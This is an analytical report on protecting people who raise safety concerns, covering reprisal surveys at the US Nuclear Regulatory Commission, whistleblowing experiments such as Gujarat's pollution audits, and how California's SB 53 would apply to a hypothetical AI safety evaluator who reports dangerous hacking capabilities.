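In January 2018 the NRC circulated Renee Pedersen's study of reprisal. Pedersen had managed both dissent procedures for many years. The agency made the study public that June, with some figures blacked out, in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). She uses "reprisal" to cover harassment by colleagues as well as retaliation by managers.

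Her longest series of figures comes from all-staff surveys that the inspector general commissioned every few years. In 2015, 70% of employees responded.

| Statement in the survey | Earlier result | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of the time it is safe to speak up in the NRC" | 45% agreed (1998) | 77% agreed |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% agreed (2002) | 64% agreed |
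| "I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation" | 5 points higher (2012) | 68% agreed |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% agreed (2012) | 49% agreed |
| In the past year I heard of someone who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view | Not given | 20% agreed |

Staff evidently felt much safer in 2015 than around 2000, though the first two measures had not changed significantly since 2009. In a 1994 survey about the dissent programme, only 25% of respondents found the climate for using it favourable, and someone called filing a dissent "suicidal to your career".

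The people who didn't respond could change these results considerably. In 2015, 30% of staff didn't respond. If none of them believed that staff could safely tell the truth up the chain of command, the agency-wide figure would be 45% instead of 64%. If all of them did, it would be 75%. Frightened employees may distrust a survey their employer commissioned, but contented ones may not bother with it either. A separate survey of federal employees found that the share of NRC staff who felt able to raise concerns without negative consequences rose from 65% in 2016 to 69% in 2017. The response rate rose from 62% to 76% over the same period, so the increase could be due to a change in who answered.

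The question about hearing of someone else's bad experience is particularly hard to interpret, because one widely discussed case could produce the same 20% as hundreds of separate cases. The NRC had roughly 3,200 employees in 2017, judging by its survey returns, so that case would have to reach about 640 of them.

In 2015, about a third of staff thought that using the dissent procedures harmed a career and about half didn't know, which leaves perhaps one in six who thought it did no harm. Even so, about 62% said they would be willing to use the procedures in appropriate circumstances. Around 15% said they would not, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as a reason, so roughly one in eight employees would avoid the procedures at least partly out of fear.

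Pedersen wrote that perception matters as much as reality in cases of reprisal. This is true of the decision to report, because a mistaken fear keeps people quiet just as an accurate one does. Reality matters more when deciding whether a manager has done something wrong, or which remedy would help. For example, publishing the records of past dissenters could reduce the fear if it is mistaken, but would make people more afraid if it is accurate.

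Some of the fear may have had a legal basis. The NRC had told its staff that the federal law protecting nuclear whistleblowers covered them, but it removed that statement from their training in 2017 because it was unsettled whether the law did. NRC inspectors may therefore have had less certain protection under that law than workers at the plants they inspected.

### What happened to people who dissented

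The Office of Enforcement also surveyed people who had actually used the procedures. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports its results for employees who had filed a non-concurrence:

- 75% said they received a poor performance review afterwards.
- 63% felt excluded from work activities.
- 25% thought they had missed a promotion.
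- 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them.
- 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

Government Executive doesn't give the number of people behind these figures. The first four would fit a group of only eight, in which six people reported a poor review, five reported exclusion, and two reported each of the others. The last figure requires at least 19 people, so the number of respondents may have varied by question. If the survey asked only people who had reported being harmed about particular penalties, the rates among all dissenters would be lower.

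An NRC spokesman cited the head of the agency's risk analysis division as a counterexample. The division head had formally objected to a staff paper that January and still had his management job in June. Five months is a short time to judge the effect on a career, and a division head is harder to push aside than a junior engineer.

The survey of people who filed differing professional opinions was even smaller. The NRC blacked out the survey's results in the released study, arguing that readers might identify the respondents. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, says that confidential sources gave him the missing page. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC. He inferred from the percentages that nine people had answered in 2013. In the later survey, 100% of respondents reported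 a negative consequence, but he acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent.

If two of nine respondents report a penalty, the rate is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 60%. Pedersen herself warned against using these surveys to estimate how common reprisal was. They are better evidence of the kinds of harm dissenters believed they had suffered, such as reassignment, exclusion and poor reviews.

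### Checking the complaints against records

The agency's inspector general, who is independent of its managers, examined some of these complaints in a 2010 audit of the non-concurrence procedure. Staff had claimed that managers gave them lower ratings for using it. The auditors confirmed that several had received a lower score in the rating period immediately after they filed, but could not establish that the non-concurrence was the reason.

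The auditors found "several" cases in which employees who had dissented received lower scores. This is stronger evidence than a survey can provide, because the scores were in personnel files and did not depend on anyone's memory or mood. But some employees' ratings fall every year whether or not they dissent, so the finding would mean much more alongside the rate of lower scores among colleagues who had not dissented.

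Even that comparison would take years to make. If ratings normally fall for 10% of staff and dissenting doubles this to 20%, an investigator would need about 90 dissenters to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Staff now use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, so reaching that many cases would take at least nine years. Throughout that time, the agency could truthfully say it had no proof that dissenting doubled the risk of a lower rating, though such an increase would matter a great deal to each dissenter.

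Formal complaints are no better a measure of reprisal. Pedersen asked several NRC offices and the staff union how many reports of reprisal they had received, and found there may have been five in three years. Nobody collected these reports centrally, so several offices could count the same complaint. A report of reprisal could also be part of a complaint about age or sex discrimination.

Pedersen gives plausible reasons people might not complain. A grievance could go to the managers the employee was accusing, and the inspector general could refer an allegation back to them. The agency also had no specific policy on reprisal for technical dissent. It did have a detailed policy on harassment related to characteristics such as race and sex, and received about 30 complaints a year under it. Anyone on the staff could make those complaints, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a clear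 procedure probably does lead people to report more cases.

The NRC has since adopted a policy for handling allegations of retaliation over safety concerns. Under the 2023 directive, the inspector general should, on request, make reasonable efforts to provide the number of reprisal allegations, investigations and substantiated cases. Some members of the group Pedersen consulted had thought a new policy was unnecessary.

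She also proposed an advisory panel to review personnel decisions before managers carried them out. She gives the example of a supervisor who wants to lower an employee's communication rating because a non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would ask whether the employee's other writing had also got worse. If it had, the supervisor could base the rating on that, but if only the dissent was badly written, the panel might advise leaving the rating alone. A manager who thought Nadia's work was careless could make a similar check by looking for the same faults in those of her tests that had found no danger.

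### The NRC's standard for other employers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also examines how nuclear companies treat their workers. An inspection found a "chilled work environment" at one company, Holtec, meaning that a fear of raising concerns had spread beyond an isolated case (NRC, 2026).

When 20% or more of a company's employees say they fear retaliation, the NRC has traditionally treated this as a possible reason for managers to act. In her study for the NRC, Pedersen reported that about 20% of the agency's own employees thought speaking up could lead to reprisal, but she concluded that the data did not establish that the agency had a chilled work environment.

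Lochbaum disagrees, pointing out that the agency's definition requires only that several people perceive a risk of reprisal. He is right about the wording, but almost any large employer would meet that definition. His comparison with nuclear plants is more persuasive, because the NRC itself chose the 20% level and applied it to other workplaces. He also says that in all but one of his years at the Union, more NRC employees contacted him than workers from all the nuclear plants combined. NRC employees may have had more reason to contact him, though, because plant workers can take a concern to the NRC and NRC employees have no equivalent regulator.

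The NRC's problems are not unusual in government. In a 2010 report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal workers, found that most employees who had disclosed wrongdoing or filed a grievance believed they had suffered for it. But grievances include ordinary disputes about pay or leave, so the finding is weak evidence about technical dissent.

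An outside investigator can find cases that neither surveys nor complaints reveal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the Department of Energy, whose nuclear and research sites are largely run by contractors. Department officials described instances in which little or nothing happened after someone intimidated contractor employees who had raised concerns. They also described a subcontractor that lost its work after reporting safety concerns. In another case, a contractor allegedly dismissed an employee for cooperating with GAO. Talking to an investigator can therefore be as risky as making the original report, so some witnesses may not come forward during an inspection.

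### Faster reviews since 2026

The NRC revised its procedures for handling dissent in March 2026. Congress had told it to keep a dissent's effect on its schedule in proportion to the issue's safety significance, and a presidential order had called for faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended quicker reviews and ways to resolve a dissent without escalating it.

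Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target time for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. The NRC tested the new procedure on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 days. Reviewers now work only on the dissent until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal duties.

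Faster reviews benefit dissenters as well as the agency. An objection is less useful if the answer comes after the reactor has restarted, and a shorter dispute gives resentment less time to build up. Mike King, the executive director for operations, says the reviews will be as thorough as before. Two pilot cases are too few to test that claim, and neither was a dispute about an established position.

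The agency also now ranks each dissent by its importance for safety and gives the more important ones more resources. This makes sense for a dispute about paperwork, but when people disagree about the size of a risk, whoever does the ranking has to judge part of the dispute before the panel meets. If Nadia's employer ranked her finding this way, using its own estimate of a 1% chance of attack, her argument that the chance was 10% would get a quick review by a small team. Ranking a dissent by the risk that the dissenter alleges would avoid this, but it would give dissenters a reason to exaggerate.

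Panels also need experts, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees, many of them senior specialists, had left in 16 months while 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. A smaller agency has fewer people who understand a technical dispute and don't work for a manager involved in it.

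The new procedure arrived during a revision of the agency's rules that includes 27 separate rulemakings. In a letter on 18 September, the Democratic lawmakers Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked for every dissent that staff had filed about the revision, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Harrison observed that the number of dissents can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. If staff have filed only a few, they may broadly agree with the changes or be afraid to object, so the lawmakers will learn more from the dissents' content than from their number.

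### Asking evaluators at AI companies

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of the NRC's procedure for a possible government project to build highly advanced AI. She distinguishes channels that only report a dissent to leaders from those that have to resolve it, and prefers the second kind for technical disputes. Members of the project's internal audit team could serve on the panels, and a surrogate could represent anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Her proposal draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, so it doesn't show how AI evaluators would respond to such a system.

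The NRC's experience suggests that it would be hard to learn about career consequences by surveying safety staff. If one of the eight members of Nadia's team reports in a company survey that an adverse finding led to a poor review, the manager who wrote the review will know who answered. The company could withhold the team's results, as the NRC did, but then nobody outside the company could use them. An independent organisation could combine answers from several companies, which would protect respondents better and produce a larger sample.

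How a survey of safety staff recruited people would matter as much as how many it reached. Inviting them through a whistleblower support group would mainly reach people who had already been harmed, as in the survey by Kenny and colleagues. Inviting everyone who had worked on a safety evaluation in the past year would also reach people whose employers had welcomed their findings. The survey should include former employees too, or it would miss anyone who had left because of a finding. The NRC surveys employees who leave, and 7% of those who responded between January 2014 and March 2017 named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision.

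The most useful questions would be about events that someone else could check. Asking Nadia whether she feels safe raising concerns measures her confidence in her employer. If she is asked instead whether her computing budget fell in the six months after her last adverse finding, an inspector can compare her answer with the company's accounts. The inspector could then compare her budget with those of colleagues whose findings had favored the launch. With access to the test logs, the inspector could also ask other experts whether Nadia's finding was sound, to help judge whether her manager had a fair reason to think less of her work.

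## Experiments and changes in law that test protection and rewards

Comparing Nadia's budget with her colleagues' might show that her employer punished her, but not what would have prevented it. Employers that protect evaluators probably differ from others in many ways, and might have received honest reports without the protection. An experiment avoids this problem by protecting some people at random and comparing them with the rest. The most ambitious experiment involved auditors whose clients, like Nadia's employer, wanted a clean result.

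### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that files a false report can lose its certification, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards evidently weren't working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

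The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random to spend two years under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
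- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these plants without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower ones. Under the new rules, such false readings were 80% less common, which implies a rate of about 6%.

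The researchers chose many of the plants for repeat measurement because their auditors also worked under the new rules, so the 29% may not be typical of the whole industry. But this choice made it possible to compare the same audit firms under the old and new rules in the same year. The firms reported more honestly at the plants that could not choose or pay them, so a few dishonest firms that the new rules happened to exclude can't explain the false readings.

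Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, the team measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an honest audit put them at the greatest risk. Accurate reports probably would have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

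Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Randomly assigning auditors stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one, but the auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee and knew that someone might check their work. Testing every combination of the four changes would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few to measure most effects well. The changes also depend on one another. A fixed fee doesn't help if a plant can add a bribe, and repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. The researchers have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

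The results are encouraging for the part of Nadia's work that others can repeat. An outside team could rerun a random fifth of her hacking tests, and if she didn't know their scores in advance, she couldn't match them by agreeing with her manager, as workers do in Prendergast's theory of yes men. The team would need the same model version, software and amount of computing power, since a less thorough test would tend to give a lower score. But repeating the test wouldn't settle whether the chance of an attack is 10% or 1%. Embedding an outside evaluator at an AI company also wouldn't help much if the company could still choose, pay and replace her.

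### Protection from dismissal in the laboratory

Gujarat's auditors worked for outside firms. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) used a laboratory experiment to study employees who might lose their jobs. The experiment had about 650 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. The main comparison involved 240 of them, half with protection and half without.

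Participants played 30 rounds for money in changing groups of four. An employer could break a rule to gain 50 points at the expense of a bystander. An employee saw whether the employer had done so and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor didn't know whether the employer was guilty, but an investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer lost 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who earned nothing for that round if dismissed. In the protected version, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had reported, even falsely.

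Some employees in the game were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they had reported. Others were more productive, and dismissing them cost the employer money. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who had reported, compared with 1% of those who had kept quiet, so some people evidently wanted to retaliate even against strangers.

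| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Share of all reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
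| Share of reports the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Violations that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led to more true reports, but prosecutors did not detect more violations, and employers did not commit fewer. Employees reported roughly 70% of violations without protection and 90% with it. However, prosecutors investigated a smaller share of the reports, so the share of violations both reported and investigated fell from about 65% to just under 60%.

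Prosecutors had a good reason to be more selective. Given the points they could gain or lose, investigating made sense only if the employer had at least a two in three chance of being guilty, but with protection, only 58% of reports were true. A regulator with a limited budget would face a similar choice.

Unfounded reports don't fully explain the prosecutors' behaviour, though. In a further comparison, Mechtenberg and colleagues protected employees in one group if the prosecutor investigated their report, and in another only if the investigation also found a violation. The stricter rule removed most of the unfounded reports without discouraging true ones, and raised the share of reports that were true from 54% to 76%. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both groups. They may have assumed that protected employees were less trustworthy and not noticed when this stopped being true.

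Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the stricter rule, because it can take years to establish whether a report was right. They cite a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer and lost in several national courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. The rule would be even worse for Nadia, since nobody may ever establish whether her estimate was right. The reasonable belief standard would at least protect her in the meantime, though it would also protect some people whose reports are unfounded.

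The experiment probably exaggerates how much protection increases false reports. A false accusation had no consequences for the employee in the game, whereas at work it can ruin a reputation. The number of unfounded reports also depended on job security. When the researchers made replacements no more productive than the worst employees, only about 5% of unprotected employees reported an innocent employer. With protection, that share still rose to 61% among less productive employees and 48% among the others, but employers also committed somewhat less misconduct.

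The game may also exaggerate the benefits, because it gave the employer no way to retaliate against a protected employee. Under a law against retaliation, a manager can still dismiss the employee and argue about it later, and the law offers little protection against not being invited to a launch review.

### Adding anonymity

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at the same university that compared protection from financial retaliation with anonymity. In it, 147 students played managers, employees and bystanders. A manager could embezzle money at the bystander's expense, the employee could report it, and an authority investigated every report. The manager could then entrust money to the employee, take money from the employee, or do neither. Entrusted money tripled in value, and the employee could share it or keep it.

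"Immunity" meant that the manager could not take money from an employee who had reported. "Anonymity" meant that the manager learned of the report only after deciding how to treat the employee.

| | Neither | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees willing to report embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees willing to report an innocent manager | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
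| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who trusted the employee with money | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

True reports clearly increased and embezzlement clearly fell when immunity was introduced, but some of the change may have come from practice, because everyone played eight rounds without immunity and then eight with it. Anonymity alone changed both in the same direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance, as only 19 people played managers in the anonymous sessions.

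Embezzlement fell in this experiment, whereas misconduct stayed about the same in the main comparison by Mechtenberg and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that the authority in this experiment investigated every report, so managers could expect a true one to lead to a fine. The games differed in other ways, but the results are consistent with the pollution experiment, where the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which punishment within the company was instead mild and hesitant. Almost nobody used the reporting system, and misconduct was more common with it than without it.

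When employees had both immunity and anonymity, they made reports in 58% of rounds, but managers embezzled in only 8%. Employees reported every case of embezzlement, yet only about one report in seven was true. An official who saw only the reports would probably conclude that the protection had mainly encouraged false accusations, and would miss that it had also deterred most of the embezzlement. The same could happen at an AI company that protected its evaluators. If developers expected honest results and therefore fixed dangerous models before testing, a larger share of the remaining adverse findings would be false alarms.

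Wallmeier and Promann warn that protection may damage cooperation, since managers in sessions with both kinds of protection trusted their employees less often than managers in sessions with anonymity alone. However, some of the lost trust may not have been worth keeping. In the sessions without anonymity, managers seem to have been more willing to trust employees who had kept quiet about the managers' embezzlement, a kind of loyalty the bystander had little reason to value. The evidence for this difference in trust is weak.

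### Paying people to report

Rewards compensate people for retaliation instead of trying to prevent it. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) tested rewards on 324 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each invented firm, a manager could break the law to increase a fund shared with two employees, at the expense of six people who represented the public. The researchers asked each employee whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and, in half of the versions, also brought a $5 reward.

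The experiment also varied whether members of the public knew they were being harmed and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers expected people who knew of the harm to see the whistleblower as a hero, and people who didn't know to see the whistleblower as a disloyal employee.

| | Would report without a reward | Would report for a reward |
|---|---|---|
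| Public unaware of harm, no messages | 3 of 14 | 17 of 28 |
| Public unaware of harm, messages | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Public aware of harm, no messages | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Public aware of harm, messages | 4 of 18 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, 45% of employees would report for a reward and 19% without one. The groups are very small, so the individual rows are less reliable than the total. The reward in the experiment was $5 at the end of an afternoon, while real rewards are much less certain and can take years to arrive. Since the researchers asked only about guilty managers, the experiment can't show whether rewards attract false reports.

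Some researchers argue that rewards can displace moral motives. An employee who would have reported out of duty may be put off if the money makes the report look greedy, to others or to herself. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes another experiment and reports that financial incentives discourage whistleblowing in some contexts. Wallmeier and Promann also cite a field experiment by Fiorin in which education workers became less willing to report absent colleagues when they would be paid for it and the colleagues would face consequences.

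Butler and colleagues looked for this effect and mostly didn't find it. Rewards were no less effective when the public could judge the whistleblower, and the public sent paid whistleblowers more approving messages than unpaid ones. In the third row of the table, though, the reward made no difference. The researchers suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive, but with 16 people in each group the result could easily be due to chance.

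The studies may disagree partly because they looked at different people and different rewards. Reporting a colleague who skips work is more personal than reporting a manager who harms the public, and a small payment may make reporting feel mercenary without being large enough to change anyone's mind. Large rewards seem to work better. Butler and colleagues cite a calculation by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds in industries where the False Claims Act offered them a reward, against 14% in other industries. Those industries differ in other ways, but Dey and colleagues also found more lawsuits after courts increased the rewards.

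Public approval may be a less reliable reward for an evaluator than money. Expecting to be judged by the public made employees less willing to report harm that the public didn't know about. The harm Nadia warns about hasn't happened and may never happen, so the public may see only someone who delayed a popular product.

### Changes in law and public attention

Volunteers in laboratory games risk only a few dollars and don't have to keep working for their manager afterward. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, compare such games with other methods, including invented scenarios and people's memories of real events, and regard finding a valid way to study whistleblowing as a challenge. Changes in law affect real careers, but researchers usually can't choose who is affected. Comparing Europe with the United States, for example, would reveal little about any one rule,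 because their laws differ considerably in both protection and rewards, as Bigus and Momsen (2023) note in *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the rules and research.

*Protected but Punished?* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025) studies what happened to wages after legislators strengthened whistleblower protection. It finds that companies with a history of misconduct may respond by lowering their employees' pay, largely because of secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements. One possible explanation is that these companies had been paying partly for silence, and a secrecy agreement is worth less to them if a new law lets employees report misconduct despite it.

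A company with a record of misconduct may also have other reasons to cut pay, such as fines or lost customers, so the interpretation depends on how well the comparison companies match. If the explanation is right, protection lowers pay for everyone who works there, including people who never report anything. The law may still work, because an employee who earns less also loses less when the company dismisses her, so by the reporting inequality she should be slightly more willing to speak.

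Public attention can change what people expect to happen to them if they report a problem, even when the law stays the same. In *Minority Whistleblowers*, Sussek (2023) examined complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, about physical dangers such as unguarded machinery and missing fall protection. Sussek compared counties where federal employment law explicitly protected LGBTQ+ employees with counties where it didn't. During Pride Month, when the LGBTQ+ community receives more public attention, complaints rose in the less protected counties relative to the others.

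The workplaces had probably not become more dangerous. Companies rarely change their safety equipment for a single month, and Sussek found no sign that misconduct had changed. The effect was also concentrated in states where more people identify as LGBTQ+. But the analysis compares places rather than individuals, so it can't establish that LGBTQ+ employees made the additional complaints.

A survey experiment by Sussek, which randomly assigned people to answer in April or in June, gives more direct evidence. LGBTQ+ respondents were more willing to report misconduct in June, compared with other employees, and less worried about retaliation, their reputation and the public's reaction. Although respondents only said what they would do, their answers and the complaints together suggest that people hold back real safety concerns because of the treatment they expect, and that this expectation can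 change within weeks.

Publicity about whistleblowers in general may not have the same effect, because much of it concerns people who lost their jobs, whereas Pride Month celebrates a community. Coverage of Devin Kim's dismissal could make another evaluator more afraid, even if every article took his side.

### Which protections have the best evidence

Independent appointment and pay of evaluators rank first because the Gujarat experiment is the only one here that randomly changed the working conditions of professional evaluators and then measured both the accuracy of their findings and the harm itself. The ranking applies to the whole package the experiment tested, including higher fees and repeat measurements. A company that let an outside body appoint its evaluators but skipped the repeat measurements would be trying something the experiment didn't test.

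Rewards rank second because the results from laboratory experiments and real lawsuits are mostly consistent. In 2014 the Bank of England's supervisory arm and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told a parliamentary committee that there was no empirical evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of reports. Butler and colleagues call this incorrect, and the evidence for incentives has since become stronger. But rewards are still poorly suited to Nadia's case if her employer has committed no violation that can be fined.

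Bans on retaliation are third. In both Hamburg experiments, employees reported more violations when the employer couldn't punish them, which is good evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet. The evidence that a legal ban removes that fear is much weaker, because a ban protects people only as far as it is enforced. A ban might still help Nadia more than a reward would, if it covers disagreements about risk.

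The evidence for anonymity is the weakest, consisting of one small experiment in which it had no clear effect unless combined with immunity. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting for AI whistleblowers, along with rewards and protection. But their sample includes only people who reported, just 13% of them anonymously, so they can't compare these people with employees who stayed silent because they had no anonymous channel.

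An experiment on the scale of Gujarat's would be difficult in AI because there are too few companies to divide into two groups, but a regulator could randomise individual tests. It could tell evaluators in advance which randomly selected tests an outside team would repeat, and secretly have the team repeat a sample of the others. If evaluators reported higher danger scores on the tests they expected someone to check, and the outside team's scores showed no such difference, the evaluators had probably been understating the danger in the other tests.

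## What the law protects when an AI evaluator reports a danger

A ban on retaliation would help Nadia only if it covered disagreements about the size of a risk, and most American whistleblower laws don't cover these. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about dangers to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for people at private companies generally cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud, and most state laws also require a violation.

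What Nadia can safely report therefore depends on where she works, whether she is an employee or a contractor, and whom she tells. It may soon also depend on Congress, where several AI bills were pending at the start of December 2026.

### Catastrophic risks under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering Nadia's job. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies that also earn more than $500 million a year have extra duties. When LawAI published *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, though other companies have probably done so since with newer models.

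The law protects warnings about danger only if they come from a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm.

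Nadia tests models for dangerous abilities, so she should qualify, but her colleagues can be less sure that they do. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". LawAI thinks it probably covers most people whose work relates to safety and could even include everyone in information security. A programmer alarmed by Nadia's scores can't know which reading a court would adopt.

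Nadia doesn't have to be right about the danger. Under the text published by FindLaw, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of these things:

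- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Nadia's finding may not fit this list. Her tests show that the model can automate an attack on a well-defended target, and the most likely danger is that a criminal will tell it to carry one out. LawAI reads the law as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large they are. On that reading, the law would protect Nadia if she warned that the model might attack a hospital network on its own, but not if she warned that a gang might use it for the same attack. She could argue that a criminal who types one instruction and walks away is not providing meaningful oversight, but she would need a court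 to agree.

The size of the harm is another obstacle. Suppose Nadia puts the chance of a serious attack at 10% and thinks one in five such attacks would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of a catastrophe is then 2%, and the definition sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material". A fall in share prices wouldn't count toward the $1 billion, because Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025) excludes lost equity value from property damage. LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from reporting, and notes that a danger to 49 people would apparently not be enough.

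The evaluator may report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law doesn't expressly protect her if she goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

Because her manager is on the list, Nadia's ordinary test report could be a protected disclosure. This matters because evaluators may suffer for a finding long before they think of themselves as whistleblowers. But the report would need to describe the danger as well as the score. If she writes only that the model passed 70% of its hacking tests, the company can later say that nobody warned it about a catastrophe.

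### What SB 53 offers after retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the dispute continues. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. When deciding what is fair, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. The company can still discipline her for something unrelated to her report.

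An early order could be worth more to Nadia than a payment years later, since it might keep her in her job while her skills and contacts are current. The state's own penalty is much less of a deterrent, at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The board could then see Nadia's full argument. But she found the problem three weeks before launch, so a quarterly update might arrive after the model is on sale.

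Anonymity would be hard to maintain in a team of eight, especially if only a few people had seen the test results. LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

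### When the company has broken a rule

California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in every industry. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a state or federal law or regulation. They may report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. A notice from CSUDH, a California state university, also lists unsafe working conditions among the things employees may report. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the statute applies even if disclosing the information is part of the employee's job, so an evaluator doesn't lose protection just because her employer pays her to find problems.

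SB 53 adds to the violations employees can report under this older statute. Large developers must now publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they handle catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any employee can report a breach of these duties, including the programmer who doesn't know whether he is "covered".

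So a company that ignores its own safety policy may now be breaking the law. That doesn't help Nadia if the policy lets the chief executive overrule her.

Nadia may be better protected if she complains about how the company describes her test than about the launch itself. Suppose the company announces that the model stayed below the framework's threshold for hacking, but her scores show that it didn't. She can report a false statement about the framework without predicting how many people an attack would hurt. The company can avoid making a false statement by publishing her result accurately, along with its reasons for launching anyway. That would be better for the public, but she would have no violation to report.

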